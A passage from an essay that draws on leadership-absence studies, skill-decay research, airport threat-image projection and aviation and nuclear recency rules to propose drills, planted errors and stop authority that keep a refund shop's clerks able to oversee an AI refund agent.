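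In the first five rounds, teams with directive leaders averaged 7.3 points and teams with empowering leaders averaged −3.5. Scores could be negative because teams lost points when the enemy destroyed their equipment. The empowered teams then improved faster, but their final scores were not significantly different from those of the directed teams. In the researchers' growth model, the two groups draw level at about the tenth round, the last of the game. Lorinkova and colleagues write that the empowered teams eventually overtook the others, but it is safer to say they caught up. Nobody knows whether they would have pulled ahead in a longer game.

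The teams' behavior suggests why the gap closed. Each kind of intelligence equipment was reliable in only one part of the map, and the teams had to find out which. In the last five rounds, empowered teams more often sent the equipment where it was reliable. They also coordinated refueling better, and their members agreed more closely afterward about who did what. Knowing what colleagues can do would help if a leader disappeared, because the members would have to divide the work themselves.

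The same person led each team through all ten rounds, though, and even the empowering leaders could still change decisions. Lorinkova and colleagues doubt that a team can switch successfully from a directive leader to an empowering one, but they didn't test a switch. They also say they have little idea how an empowered team would respond to a directive leader afterward.

A fairly small change to the experiment would test this. The researchers could remove half of the leaders after round five, let those teams play three rounds alone, and then bring the leaders back. Scores in round six would show how ready the teams were. After returning, the leaders could make a few bad changes on purpose, and the researchers could count how often members objected to see how much influence they had kept.

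### Applying this to an AI agent

Nobody in these studies worked with an AI agent, so the findings apply to the refund agent only by analogy. That analogy suggests three roles for the agent, depending on what it does.

The agent could substitute for the human manager, since clerks who ask it about the returns policy need the manager less. Some senior staff at Anthropic had noticed that junior colleagues were asking them fewer questions. During an outage, clerks might have to turn to a manager who had got out of the habit of answering their questions.

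The agent could also neutralize the manager. Suppose the manager wants clerks to be stricter with customers who keep reporting missing parcels, but the agent pays these claims before any clerk sees them. Even if the clerks understand and agree with the manager, the payments will still go out. Better guidance wouldn't help until someone changed the agent or its permissions.

Finally, written procedures and skilled staff could substitute for the agent. The shop could test the written procedures by giving only some desks an up-to-date handbook, then switching the agent off for a morning. Suppose desks with the handbook fall from 19 correct decisions out of 20 to 15, while desks without it fall from 18 to 11. The handbook reduces the loss from seven correct decisions to four, so it is a partial substitute. If both groups lost seven, it would not be a substitute, although it could still be worth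 having.

Studies of leaders give some reason to expect the less impressive result. Howell and Dorfman found in a hospital that only formal rules and goals replaced leaders' influence on job satisfaction and commitment, which are attitudes rather than performance. A handbook is also useful only if someone keeps it current. That could be harder when an agent does the work, because no clerk comes across its mistakes.

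The analogy is limited because subordinates don't normally have to check their leader. Another limit is that people want praise and promotion from a supervisor but can't expect either from a refund agent, so the routes to dependence that Kark and colleagues found may hardly apply. In that respect, clerks could find an agent easier to contradict than a boss.

In another respect, the agent could make people more dependent than a supervisor does. Supervisors go to meetings, fall ill and take vacations, so their staff regularly practice working without them. An agent that works around the clock gives clerks no such practice unless it fails or the shop turns it off. It may also make many more decisions than a supervisor could, leaving fewer for the clerks.

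The shop could adapt the dependence questionnaire by replacing "my direct supervisor" with "the agent", but it should check the answers against what the clerks do. A clerk who says they often challenge the agent should have reversed some of its decisions, or at least opened the cases.

### Before and after a leader returns

None of the surveys described here measured people before and after a leader resumed control. Eisenbeiß and Boerner came closest with their statements about vacations, but they asked what usually happens and didn't compare people's work before, during and after one. A 1970s laboratory experiment by Langer and Benevento is more relevant to role reversion. People who had spent time as someone's "assistant" did worse at a task they had previously done well, though the experiment didn't involve a real leader returning to a workplace.

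A supervisor's parental leave would be a good opportunity for a proper study, because organizations know the dates months ahead and the timing has little to do with how well the team is performing. The repeated tests proposed for an outage at the refund desk would work here too, and similar teams whose supervisors stayed could serve as the comparison. Researchers should score decisions from records and count how often people challenge the supervisor, so that the results don't depend on self-reports.

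They would also have to separate the acting leader from everyone else. Most teams get a deputy when the supervisor is away, so the other members may follow instructions as before and get little practice working without a leader. The deputy gets that practice, and also has to give up authority when the supervisor returns.

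## Company records of absent, interim and returning leaders

Company records let researchers study a chief executive's absence, whereas a supervisor's leave seldom produces records they can use. Companies report their earnings and name their chief executives, often for decades, so researchers can follow thousands of companies through a chief executive's absence, an interim chief's tenure, or a former chief's return.

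Company profit, however, measures anyone's judgment only indirectly. Suppose each of the refund agent's five wrong decisions a day costs the shop $40, or $73,000 a year in total. If an outage led the clerks to catch 80% of these errors instead of 60%, the shop would save another $14,600 a year. That is about 1.5% of a $1 million annual profit, and one unusually good or bad month of sales could hide it. Profit can also rise while judgment gets worse, for instance when a stand-in cancels maintenance. Studies of company accounts can therefore detect large effects of who is in charge, but not who noticed a mistake or objected to it.

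### Chiefs in the hospital

The best evidence on absence comes from Denmark. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) matched hospital records with the accounts of 12,753 firms from 1996 to 2012. A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay lowered the firm's ratio of operating profit to assets by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of the average ratio.

A summary from INSEAD, Bennedsen's business school, breaks the loss down by length of stay. *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2012), an earlier draft of the study, does the same for 8,798 firms. The table shows how far operating profitability fell in the year of the stay.

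| Chief's time in the hospital | Published study | 2012 draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 days | – | no significant change |
| 5 to 7 days | 7% | – |
| 5 days or more | – | 7.6% |
| 10 days or more | about 12% (one percentage point) | 12% |

In the draft, stays of 30 days or more did not cause a significantly larger loss than shorter ones, though the estimates were imprecise. The researchers suggest that a long absence may give some firms time to adapt, as a long outage would give the refund clerks.

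Time in the hospital understates time away from work. Danish employees who spent four to six days in the hospital were absent for an average of 39 days that year, compared with seven for employees with no hospital stay. A chief's five-day stay may therefore have meant a month or more of absence or reduced work.

The study's main strength is that it compares each firm with itself under the same chief executive, in years with and without a hospital stay. This removes lasting differences that could distort a comparison between firms, such as hospitalized executives being older on average and tending to run older firms. A bad year could still have made the executive ill, or the executive could have waited for a convenient time to seek treatment. But the results were similar when the researchers repeated the analysis with illnesses that medical research doesn't link to stress, and with the deadliest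 diseases, for which nobody would delay treatment.

In the published study, the loss was about half as large when other senior managers went into the hospital. The draft, which picked one senior manager at random from each firm each year, found no significant loss.

So firms did depend on their chiefs, but their staff hadn't necessarily learned to be dependent. A refund team that loses its best clerk for a month will also get less done, even if the other seven are as capable as ever. If staff became more dependent over time, a chief's absence should hurt more the longer that chief had been in charge. The draft's results partly fit this, with significant losses when the absent chief had three to seven years in the job and mostly none when the chief was newer. But new chiefs may contribute less, and the effect on profitability was again not significant for the chiefs who had served longest.

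### Recovery after the chief's return

Only the draft gives figures for later years. Profitability was still lower one year after a hospital stay, though by less, and after two years there was no significant effect. The lower profitability after one year is probably due partly to accounting dates, since a stay in December mostly affects the following year's results. Some chief executives may also still have been recovering.

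This shows that the firms' profits recovered, but not that anyone kept an ability gained while the chief was away. If the staff had become much better at running the firm, and profits reflected it, one might expect profits to end up above their old level. The draft doesn't show such a gain, but a modest one could easily be missed in annual accounts.

Repeated absences are a better test of carry-over. If managing without the chief prepares people for the next time, a second hospital stay should do less damage than the first. In the draft's data, 3,167 firms had at least one stay, and 4,943 firm-years included a stay, so up to 1,776 of those firm-years (36%) were repeats. When the researchers counted only each chief's first stay and controlled for differences between firms, the estimated loss was about the same as when they counted every stay. INSEAD also reports that a chief's earlier health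 scares, which might have prepared the firm, made no significant difference.

If later stays had been much less harmful, counting only first stays should have produced a larger loss. The absence of a larger loss is only weak evidence against a strong carry-over effect in these firms. A second stay may involve a more serious illness, which could cancel out the benefit of better preparation, and some of the people who coped the first time may have left.

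### Chiefs who die in office

Even when losing a chief executive hurts companies on average, some may do better without theirs. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026) studied 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died between 1980 and 2012. After the 152 sudden deaths, share prices changed little on average, but they fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth. Prices tended to fall when the chief executive was under 59 and rise when the chief executive was over 65.

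Investors' reactions seem to have been justified. Companies whose share-price reactions were in the worst third failed 8.5 percentage points more often over the next three years than similar companies whose chief had not died. Those in the best third failed 5.7 points less often.

The change in a company's results after its chief dies reflects the difference between the old chief and the successor, so it reveals little about how the staff coped in between. But these results vary widely, which is a reason not to judge people by what happens when they take over. During an outage, barely competent clerks may make better decisions than a bad refund agent, while competent clerks will look worse than an excellent one. The shop should compare its clerks with what the job requires instead of with the agent.

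The deaths also suggest that a chief matters more in a small company. Share prices fell 6.7% on average in the smallest third of companies and rose 1.6% in the largest third. The average firm in the Danish draft had sales of only about $25 million, so a chief's illness might hurt a large company less than the Danish figures imply.

### Interim chiefs

When a CEO leaves and the board has no permanent successor ready, it may appoint an interim. WorldatWork's *The CEO Left. Now What?* cites research by the consultancy WTW that found interims serve for five months on average, much longer than a ten-day outage.

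Ballinger and Marcel (2010), in *The use of an interim CEO during succession episodes and firm performance*, found that listed American companies performed worse while an interim was in charge. The effects on performance and long-term survival depended on whether the interim also chaired the board. *Appointing an Interim CEO* (2018), a note from the investment manager PanAgora, partly attributes the poor results to interims' limited freedom to act. A chair presumably has more freedom, which could explain the difference. But companies that can put their own chair in charge may also differ from the rest in other ways.

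Intintoli, Zhang and Davidson reached a more favorable conclusion in *The impact of CEO turnover on firm performance around interim successions* (2014) by separating companies whose CEO had left voluntarily from those that had forced the CEO out. *Reassessing the Impact of Interim CEOs*, in strategy+business, gives their numbers for 1984 to 2007.

| How the chief left | Departures | Interims appointed | Share with an interim |
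|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntarily | 1,275 | 37 | 2.9% |
| Forced out | 351 | 93 | 26.5% |

Boards were about nine times as likely to appoint an interim after forcing out a chief executive as after other departures. Of the companies with an interim, 72% had forced out the previous chief, compared with 17% of those that went straight to a permanent successor. Suppose that companies that force out a chief earn two percentage points less on their assets, whoever runs them. The interim group would then earn about 1.1 points less than the other group, even if interims did no harm.

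Boards also appoint interim CEOs when they are unprepared for a succession. *The Selection of an Interim CEO*, a study of 375 successions, found that boards chose interims more often when they had forced out the CEO and had no heir apparent, or when the CEO had served only briefly. *Changing of the Guards* found fewer interims at companies with a formal succession plan.

Intintoli and colleagues found no underperformance among companies that appointed an interim after forcing out their chief. This suggests that trouble before the appointment explains much of interims' bad reputation. Companies whose chief had left voluntarily did have worse operating results with an interim, but they did not do worse on the stock market. "Voluntarily" covers deaths, illness and sudden moves to another job as well as retirements, so an interim may be a sign that the board was not prepared for the departure.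 With only 37 such cases, it is hard to tell whether the interims or the lack of preparation caused the poor results.

#### Acting or waiting

Some interim chiefs put off big decisions. One told Robert Langan, who studies successions at the Spanish business school Esade, that they didn't want to hire expensive people or commit millions of dollars just before a permanent chief arrived (Esade's *Why boards hesitate to replace struggling CEOs after interim leadership*). But interims apparently do act when change is clearly needed. Cheng and Morales-Solis (2026) compared 5,144 successions in *Caretakers or Change Agents?* and found that interims made more strategic changes than permanent chiefs when the board had dismissed the previous chief for poor performance.

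During an outage, the refund clerks might act like cautious interims, settling the easy claims and leaving the disputed parcels for the agent, especially if they expect it back within days. The outage would then look well managed, but the clerks would get no practice at the decisions they are most likely to have forgotten how to make, and the agent would face all the difficult cases at once when it resumed.

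A slow change of leadership doesn't have to be harmful either. *Lame Duck CEOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that 31% of 1,739 successions were protracted, with the outgoing chief still in place. While these chiefs remained, their companies' shares returned 11% a year more than a standard risk model predicts. However, these companies still had someone in the job, so the result is better evidence about weakened leaders than about staff without a leader.

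### What boards do after an interim

The effects of an interim period can outlast it. In *Interim CEO Successions*, Langan and Deuschel (2025) studied large and mid-sized American companies from 2002 to 2016 and found that permanent chief executives who took over from an interim performed worse than those who took over directly. The gap was smaller when the information needed to choose a successor was hard to get and weigh, probably because the board made good use of the extra time. Troubled companies appoint interims more often, so part of the gap may again reflect their earlier trouble.

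Boards are also the closest parallel in company records to people who oversee an AI agent, because their job includes judging the CEO and replacing one who fails. In *Are boards reluctant to remove poorly performing successors to interim CEOs?* (2026), Langan found that CEOs who followed an interim CEO were considerably less likely to leave early because of poor performance than those who followed a permanent CEO.

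Directors who owned more shares were even more reluctant to remove a chief executive early, which suggests that they feared further damage to the company rather than to their own reputations. The fear may be justified, since share prices tended to fall when a chief executive who had followed an interim left early.

This is the closest these records come to showing how willing overseers are to replace a leader after a disruptive takeover. The directors may have recognized the poor performance and decided that another change would be worse. A refund manager could reason the same way after a chaotic outage and keep a flawed agent running because nobody can face another week without it. An easier and less disruptive way to switch the agent off might help in that case, but retraining the clerks would not.

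A board replaces a chief executive perhaps once in several years, while a clerk may have to reverse several of the agent's decisions in a day and can do so easily. Boards' reluctance to replace a chief executive is therefore more relevant to shutting down an agent than to correcting it.

### Chiefs who come back

In the cases so far, the leader who took over from the stand-in was someone new. *Boomerang CEOs*, by Chris Bingham, Travis Howell and colleagues in MIT Sloan Management Review, compares 167 former chiefs who were rehired by their companies with more than 6,000 other chiefs at S&P Composite 1500 companies between 1992 and 2017. Annual stock performance was 10.1% lower under the returning chiefs.

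Famous successes such as Steve Jobs at Apple and Howard Schultz at Starbucks were exceptions. Returning CEOs did much worse in fast-changing industries, and the researchers suggest that these CEOs' knowledge of customers and competitors was out of date. They also think many CEOs have a fairly fixed idea of how their industry works and return to what succeeded the first time.

Companies often rehire a former chief because they are in trouble, which could explain the poor results even if the chief was not at fault. Fortune's *Why boomerang CEOs aren't the worst option, according to new data* (2023) makes this argument, citing figures from the data provider Insightia that suggest returning chiefs start at a disadvantage. But the MIT Sloan article reports that returning chiefs still did worse when the researchers compared them only with other chiefs hired in a crisis, so crisis hiring alone is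 unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The crisis could still explain part of the difference, because some crises are worse than others. The researchers also point out that a board may rehire a former chief because it has failed to prepare anyone else, so companies that rehire may be worse run than other companies in a crisis. A stronger test would compare companies that rehired a former chief with companies that tried to but couldn't, perhaps because the person had accepted another job.

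Founders made up 44% of the returning chiefs but only 4% of all chiefs in the sample, and most of the returning founders did particularly badly. The average may therefore be too pessimistic for a professional manager who returns after a year or two.

Like a returning chief, the AI agent at the refund desk may resume control with outdated information. During a ten-day outage, the clerks may learn that a courier has lost a van full of parcels, or agree on a new rule for repeat claims. Unless someone updates the agent, its decisions won't reflect these changes, so the first days after it resumes control are a bad time to stop checking them. The agent is easier to update than a founder with a fixed idea, but only if the clerks have written down what changed.

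None of this measures what the staff retained. A company's share price may fall because the returning chief ignored good advice or because nobody gave any, and the 167 cases can't show which.

### Former chiefs who stay as chair

Sometimes the old leader gives up the job but keeps some control. *When the Former CEO Stays on as Board Chair* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2012) studied 181 successions at computer hardware, software and electronics companies. In 51% of them, the former CEO was board chair when the new CEO started, and 39% of the former CEOs stayed in that role for at least a year.

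New chief executives changed their companies less while their predecessor was chair. By the study's estimates, a full year with the former chief as chair was associated with about 24% less change in how the company divided its spending, and its return on assets moved about 29% less from its earlier level, whether up or down. These new chiefs sold fewer businesses and parted with fewer senior executives, but they bought companies and hired executives about as often as other new chiefs did. Apparently, they could start their own initiatives more easily than undo their predecessor's work.

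After the former chief executive left the position of board chair, the new chief executive made more changes to spending, sold more businesses and replaced more executives. The new chiefs seem to have postponed their plans until then. Measuring independence while a former leader is still around may therefore miss objections that people have but don't voice. However, the timing of the departures wasn't random, and a chair may leave because the board already wants change. Quigley and Hambrick controlled for several signs of this, including whether the board had forced out the old chief or hired an outsider, but they could not observe the board's wishes directly.

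They also report that former chiefs held back large gains more than large losses. For return on assets, only the effect on gains was statistically significant, but the difference between the two estimates (−0.38 for gains and −0.13 for losses, with standard errors of 0.17 and 0.19) could easily be chance. They had not predicted the pattern and warn against overstating it.

The manager who bought the refund agent might resent a clerk who changes its rules, and might also set that clerk's pay. If that manager runs the desk during an outage, the clerks may add checks but hesitate to drop a bad rule the manager approved. In this respect, the manager is more like the former chief than the agent is.

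### Managers who step up for three months

Accounts and share prices show very little about deputies who take over and then return to their old jobs, so someone has to ask the deputies themselves. In 1992, fourteen senior managers at Yorkshire Water, a British utility, moved up for about three months during top managers' planned absences. Davies (1994, *Management Development*) assisted them during the promotion and interviewed them in depth at the end.

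How much the managers developed depended partly on their capacity to learn, which depended on their expectations and opportunities. It also depended on how different the new job was from the old one, how long the promotion lasted, and how much support they had from colleagues. Some managers also learned from unusual events they happened to encounter. Such events may matter for the refund clerks too, because the clerks would learn little about a new kind of fraud from ten days of routine claims.

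These are the managers' own impressions, interpreted by Davies, who had helped them, so they may make the promotions sound more useful than they were. A planned three-month absence is also much easier to manage than a sudden outage, and the deputies had not spent the previous year watching a machine do the work. Most importantly, the interviews took place as the promotions ended, so they can't show whether managers who felt more capable went on challenging their boss for years or stopped speaking up within a month of going back.

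## Drills, refresher training and tests that keep overseers able

Deputies who stand in for a manager get practice only when the manager is away. An organization can also schedule refresher drills in which people do the work without the machine. Researchers have compared several ways of refreshing a skill.

Kluge and Frank (2014), in *Counteracting skill decay*, taught people to start up a simulated plant and tested four kinds of refresher in two experiments with 68 people each. Practicing the start-up and demonstrating it both preserved the skill, though demonstrating it took more mental effort. People who rehearsed the steps without operating the plant, or answered questions about them, still knew the procedure but became moderately worse at carrying it out. For someone who oversees refund decisions, a quiz on the returns policy would therefore be a poor substitute for practice at deciding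 refunds.

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, ran a similar comparison with 240 engineering students, who trained for two hours on a simulated wastewater plant. In week 2, three quarters of them had a refresher of about 30 minutes. In week 3, everyone tried to start the plant without help. Eighty students had learned a fixed sequence of steps, 80 had to choose the last steps based on a temperature reading, and 80 had to run two sequences at once. The table shows the share of possible mistakes they made in week 3. At the end of training, the groups had averaged between 11% and 27% on this measure.

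| Refresher in week 2 | Fixed steps | Steps depend on a reading | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice: four start-ups, with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Skill test: one start-up, with a single chance to get it right | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Rehearsal: written exercises about the steps | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Across the three tasks, students who had a refresher made significantly fewer mistakes than those who had none, and practice worked significantly better than the test. Written exercises did worst on the task where the steps depended on what a reading showed. The students who did those exercises had each produced at least 100 liters of purified gas in training, but in week 3 they averaged less than one. This task is the most like a disputed refund, where the next step depends on what the clerk finds.

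The comparison somewhat favors practice, because the practice group got four attempts and a manual while the test group got one attempt. Frank and Kluge suggest that a skill test might still be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, but they report that each method took about half an hour. They also warn against applying the results to gaps of months or years, or assuming that experienced operators would lose as much skill as these novices did.

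*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022) reviews 58 studies, whose experiments had an average gap of 17 weeks, and concludes that any refresher is better than none. It found no studies of refreshers for whole teams. This matters for the refund desk because an outage affects all eight clerks at once, and teams lose some of their coordination as well as their individual skills. In one experiment in the review, the teams that performed best after a break had trained with deliberate disruptions that blocked their usual routines.

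### How often to refresh

The research doesn't give an interval that the shop could copy. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, defibrillation and emergency airway skills decline within four to six months of training, while skill at inserting a dialysis catheter lasts more than a year. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* finds no consensus on when to repeat training. Some studies report that skills last 14 months, and others report a decline after six. The 4.9-month interval calculated earlier from the retention curve was based on invented values, so the shop would have to test its clerks to find its own.

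Repeated refreshers may leave people somewhat more skilled each time. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, students practiced helping newborns breathe and returned for refreshers. Those who came back after two months took 84 seconds to begin ventilation at the start of their first refresher and 70 at the start of their second. Their practical exam scores still fell between the two courses, from 16.3 to 14.8, so only some of the benefit carried over. Students might also have become faster because they knew what the test involved.

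### Planted threats at airport checkpoints

Airport screeners, like clerks who oversee a reliable AI agent, have to watch for something that almost never happens. People miss rare targets far more often than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

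Many airports respond with threat image projection. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. If the screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. It also records every hit and miss, and EU rules require extra training for screeners who score too low.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1.2 million planted threats and 728 screeners at a European airport from 2015 to 2019. The average hit rate rose over the four years. Planted threats may have kept screeners alert, but the airport had no comparison group that worked without planted threats, and experience, training or better hiring could also explain the rise. Screeners may also have come to recognize the images, since the airport may have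 replaced only a tenth of them each year.

The scores do reflect a real ability. The airport also sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items, and screeners who caught more planted threats were more likely to find these items. Screeners overall found 79% of the real items in 1,184 covert tests, a lower share than for planted threats. The refund shop should expect its clerks to miss a larger share of the agent's real errors than of the planted ones.

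Planted threats can also look fake. A bomb may appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners and found that badly aligned threats were easier to spot. Only about one image in six had this flaw, so removing it would raise the estimated share of planted threats missed by screeners at the airport only slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%.

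Planted threats also don't stop attention from fading during a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research center for security screening, reports that when screeners had a high workload, their detection of planted threats dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster. Breaks can help, and screeners at the airport that Buser's team studied changed positions about every 20 minutes. Clerks could review the agent's decisions in short stints between other jobs, which would cost very little.

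#### What planted targets change

Laboratory experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of ordinary trials contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that each contained a T, and told students afterward where it was, the students found more of the Ts in ordinary trials without raising more false alarms. In a later version with eye tracking, detection rose from 68% to 76%.

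The improvement did not extend to kinds of target that the researchers never planted. In another experiment, 160 students looked for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking suggested that they had learned to look first at shapes similar to the planted targets, not to search more thoroughly. If the shop plants only false missing-parcel claims, its clerks may therefore get better at catching those but not at noticing when the agent has paid someone twice.

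In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 29 publications, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found that people become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, and that this shift is larger in studies with feedback after every trial. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The largest shifts came from small studies, so the overall effect is probably somewhat exaggerated. It would still be sensible for the shop to tell clerks about each planted error they caught or missed, without congratulating them on every correct approval.

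The shop should also count how often clerks reject good decisions, because a clerk who rejects everything catches every planted error. Becker's students raised almost no false alarms, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased both detection and false alarms.

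### What aviation and nuclear regulators require

In the US, eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, either in the type of airplane they fly or in an approved simulator. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, pilots who miss the deadline must fly under an examiner's supervision, with a simulated engine failure at takeoff and an instrument approach to the lowest permitted limits. For charter flights with passengers, eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications* requires the captain to have made three takeoffs and landings in 90 days as the only person handling the controls.

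These rules guarantee some practice at landing but very little at navigating without a computer or diagnosing a false instrument reading, the tasks on which the Boeing 747 pilots did worst. *Flightpath Management* (2022), broader guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that is still in force, recommends procedures and training for flying by hand, managing automated systems and monitoring, but airlines don't have to adopt them. Working-group advice on manual flying published by the FAA cites the 747 study as evidence that cognitive skills "erode quickly if not practiced", although the study can't show how quickly they erode.

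An older FAA program is probably a better model for the refund shop. Under FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2006), airlines can replace a fixed number of training hours with training and testing to a standard they derive from a detailed analysis of the job. The shop would similarly require each clerk to decide a set of disputed claims correctly, however much practice that takes.

Nuclear regulators require more regular practice. Under US rules in 2025, reactor operators had to complete a requalification program at least every two years, with a written exam and a yearly operating test. To keep an active license, they also had to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who fell short had to spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before taking charge again. An overseer who has been away for months could also start with a period of supervised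 work.

None of these texts shows that the rules work, because everyone in the job has to comply and there is no comparison group. Some of Ebbatson's 737 pilots flew quite weakly by hand just after passing their annual check, but they might have flown worse without any requirement. Health regulators also lack good evidence, because most research on skill decay covers novices and recent graduates, and its findings are inconsistent. An airline could learn more by randomly giving some pilots an extra hand-flying session each quarter and comparing the two groups at the next check.

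### AI-free sessions in medicine and software

For doctors and programmers, the equivalent of mandatory hand-flying would be regular sessions without AI. *AI as Teammate* proposes something similar for medical training, and an engineer at Anthropic did it informally. But no known trial has assigned experienced doctors or programmers to regular AI-free sessions and then tested their skills months later, and even the Norwegian colonoscopy trial took the software away only once.

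To be useful, a session would have to exercise the skills that oversight requires. Programmers who supervise coding agents could look for known errors in code that an agent wrote, since the programmers who learned a new library with AI fell furthest behind on debugging. They may gain little from writing routine code by hand once a week. Doctors could examine recorded colonoscopies with known growths, so no patient would receive a worse examination for the sake of practice.

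### Measures for a team that oversees an agent

The refund shop could take five measures to maintain its oversight capacity. The estimates of the staff time they require assume that a clerk needs four minutes to decide a request by hand, that the team reviews 200 of the agent's 1,000 daily decisions, and that a month has 22 working days.

| Measure | Parts of oversight capacity it mainly serves | Monthly cost | Likely failure |
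|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is off for one morning a month | Skill, and coordination in the team | 32 clerk-hours | The drill becomes a routine that everyone can predict |
| Clerks take turns deciding 2% of requests by hand | Skill and current knowledge | 29 clerk-hours | Clerks get the easy requests |
| Clerks write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, in 20 reviews a day | Skill and willingness to overrule | 22 clerk-hours, at three extra minutes each | Clerks write a hasty guess and then agree with the agent |
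| The shop plants six errors a day in the review queue | Attention | 22 hours to invent them, at ten minutes each | Clerks learn to recognize the planted errors |
| A named deputy may stop the agent without asking | Authority and willingness to overrule | A few hours, plus unnecessary stoppages | The deputy never uses the power |

The four measures that take up working hours would use about 7% of eight clerks' time. If the shop had cut the team to three, the measures would use about a sixth of the team's time, even though the monthly morning would take fewer hours.

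The refresher experiments suggest that working a morning without the agent would help clerks maintain their skills, though the experiments tested novices over weeks. The evidence that it would restore attention is weaker, because a later study did not reproduce the benefit found in the 1996 cockpit experiment. Drills can also become too familiar, as the 747 pilots' training with faulty instruments may have. The shop should therefore vary its drills, for example by making the courier's website unavailable or sending the most experienced clerk home. Like an announced outage, a drill can't test whether clerks would notice the agent making mistakes.

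Handling a rotating share of cases manually gives clerks practice every day. It should also keep their knowledge current, since they would see a new courier problem within days instead of at the next drill. The closest evidence is mixed, and comes from the Japanese and Polish doctors who alternated between working with and without AI. The kind of cases clerks practice on probably matters more than the number. Two percent of all requests will include few disputed parcels, so the shop should draw a larger share of its manual cases from the difficult ones.

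#### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

Clerks who commit to a decision before seeing the agent's have to work through the case themselves. Volz's flight-planning experiment and the fraction experiment make it plausible that this preserves skill, but neither tested it, and no known study has tracked overseers for months while they worked this way.

The written decisions would also help distinguish a clerk's skill from their willingness to overrule the agent. Suppose a clerk correctly refuses 30 claims that the agent would pay, then changes 12 of these decisions after seeing the agent's answer. The clerk can catch all 30 errors but is willing to overrule the agent on only 18, so more training in spotting fraud wouldn't help with the other 12. The shop could score the first decision as well as the final one to discourage hasty guesses.

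#### Planting errors safely

Of the five measures, planted errors have the most direct evidence for improving attention, as long as they resemble the errors the shop worries about. The agent's errors change when its supplier updates it, so old planted errors may train clerks to look for problems that no longer exist. The shop should base new ones on recent real mistakes, including those that clerks missed and customers reported.

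Clerks should know, as airport screeners do, that the shop plants some errors, but not which ones. Otherwise they may come to distrust the agent, as Bainbridge feared. The software must hold every planted payment so that a missed test doesn't send out real money. The shop could also run its own covert tests by asking a friend to file a false missing-parcel claim. This would test the whole process, including whether anyone looks at the case.

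#### A deputy who can stop the agent

The evidence for naming a deputy is the weakest. No known study has tested whether a deputy would stop a faulty agent sooner. Company directors are reluctant to replace another chief executive, which suggests that authority alone may not be enough. Naming a deputy could backfire if the other clerks assumed that watching the agent was now the deputy's job.

Stopping the agent regularly should make it easier to do in an emergency. The deputy could begin each monthly drill by stopping it, on a morning they choose. This would also show whether the stop button still works. The manager would have to accept some unnecessary stoppages without complaining or demanding a report, or the deputy would probably wait too long. The shop also needs a second deputy for when the first is on vacation.

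### What a test with 50 planted errors can show

Suppose a clerk catches 40 of 50 planted errors. The estimated catch rate p is 80%, and with n = 50 errors the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points. The clerk's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. If the same clerk catches 37 out of 50 three months later, the estimate drops to 74%, but the margin on the difference between the two tests is about 16 points. The clerk may have declined, stayed the same or even improved.

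The shop would need about 290 planted errors in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 80% to 70%, and about 1,100 for a fall to 75%. With six planted errors a day spread over eight clerks, each clerk sees 50 in about three months and 290 in nearly a year and a half. A slow decline in one clerk's performance could therefore go on for years before the test detected it.

The team's average is much easier to track. Testing eight clerks on 50 planted errors each gives 400 results, which reduces the margin of error to about 4 points, and two such tests would probably reveal a fall of 9 points. The comparison works only if the planted errors are equally hard both times. The shop could keep a set of errors of known difficulty and use some in each test, without showing any clerk the same error twice.

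Airports have much more data and still face this problem. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 planted threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, and reaching that took 214 threats on average. When more screeners scored close to perfect, the number needed for 0.7 rose to 189, because an easy test can't distinguish good screeners from very good ones. The shop shouldn't discipline a clerk over a result of 37 out of 50, but it could reasonably look at which 13 errors the clerk missed.

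### When the agent is better than the people

One objection to forced practice is that it wastes effort and causes mistakes when the agent outperforms people. The refund agent gets 0.5% of its decisions wrong. Suppose well-practiced clerks get 4% wrong. If they decide 20 requests a day by hand, they will make about 0.7 more mistakes a day than the agent would. At $40 per mistake, that costs about $7,400 a year, on top of roughly $8,800 in wages at $25 an hour. In medicine, a mistake could mean a missed growth.

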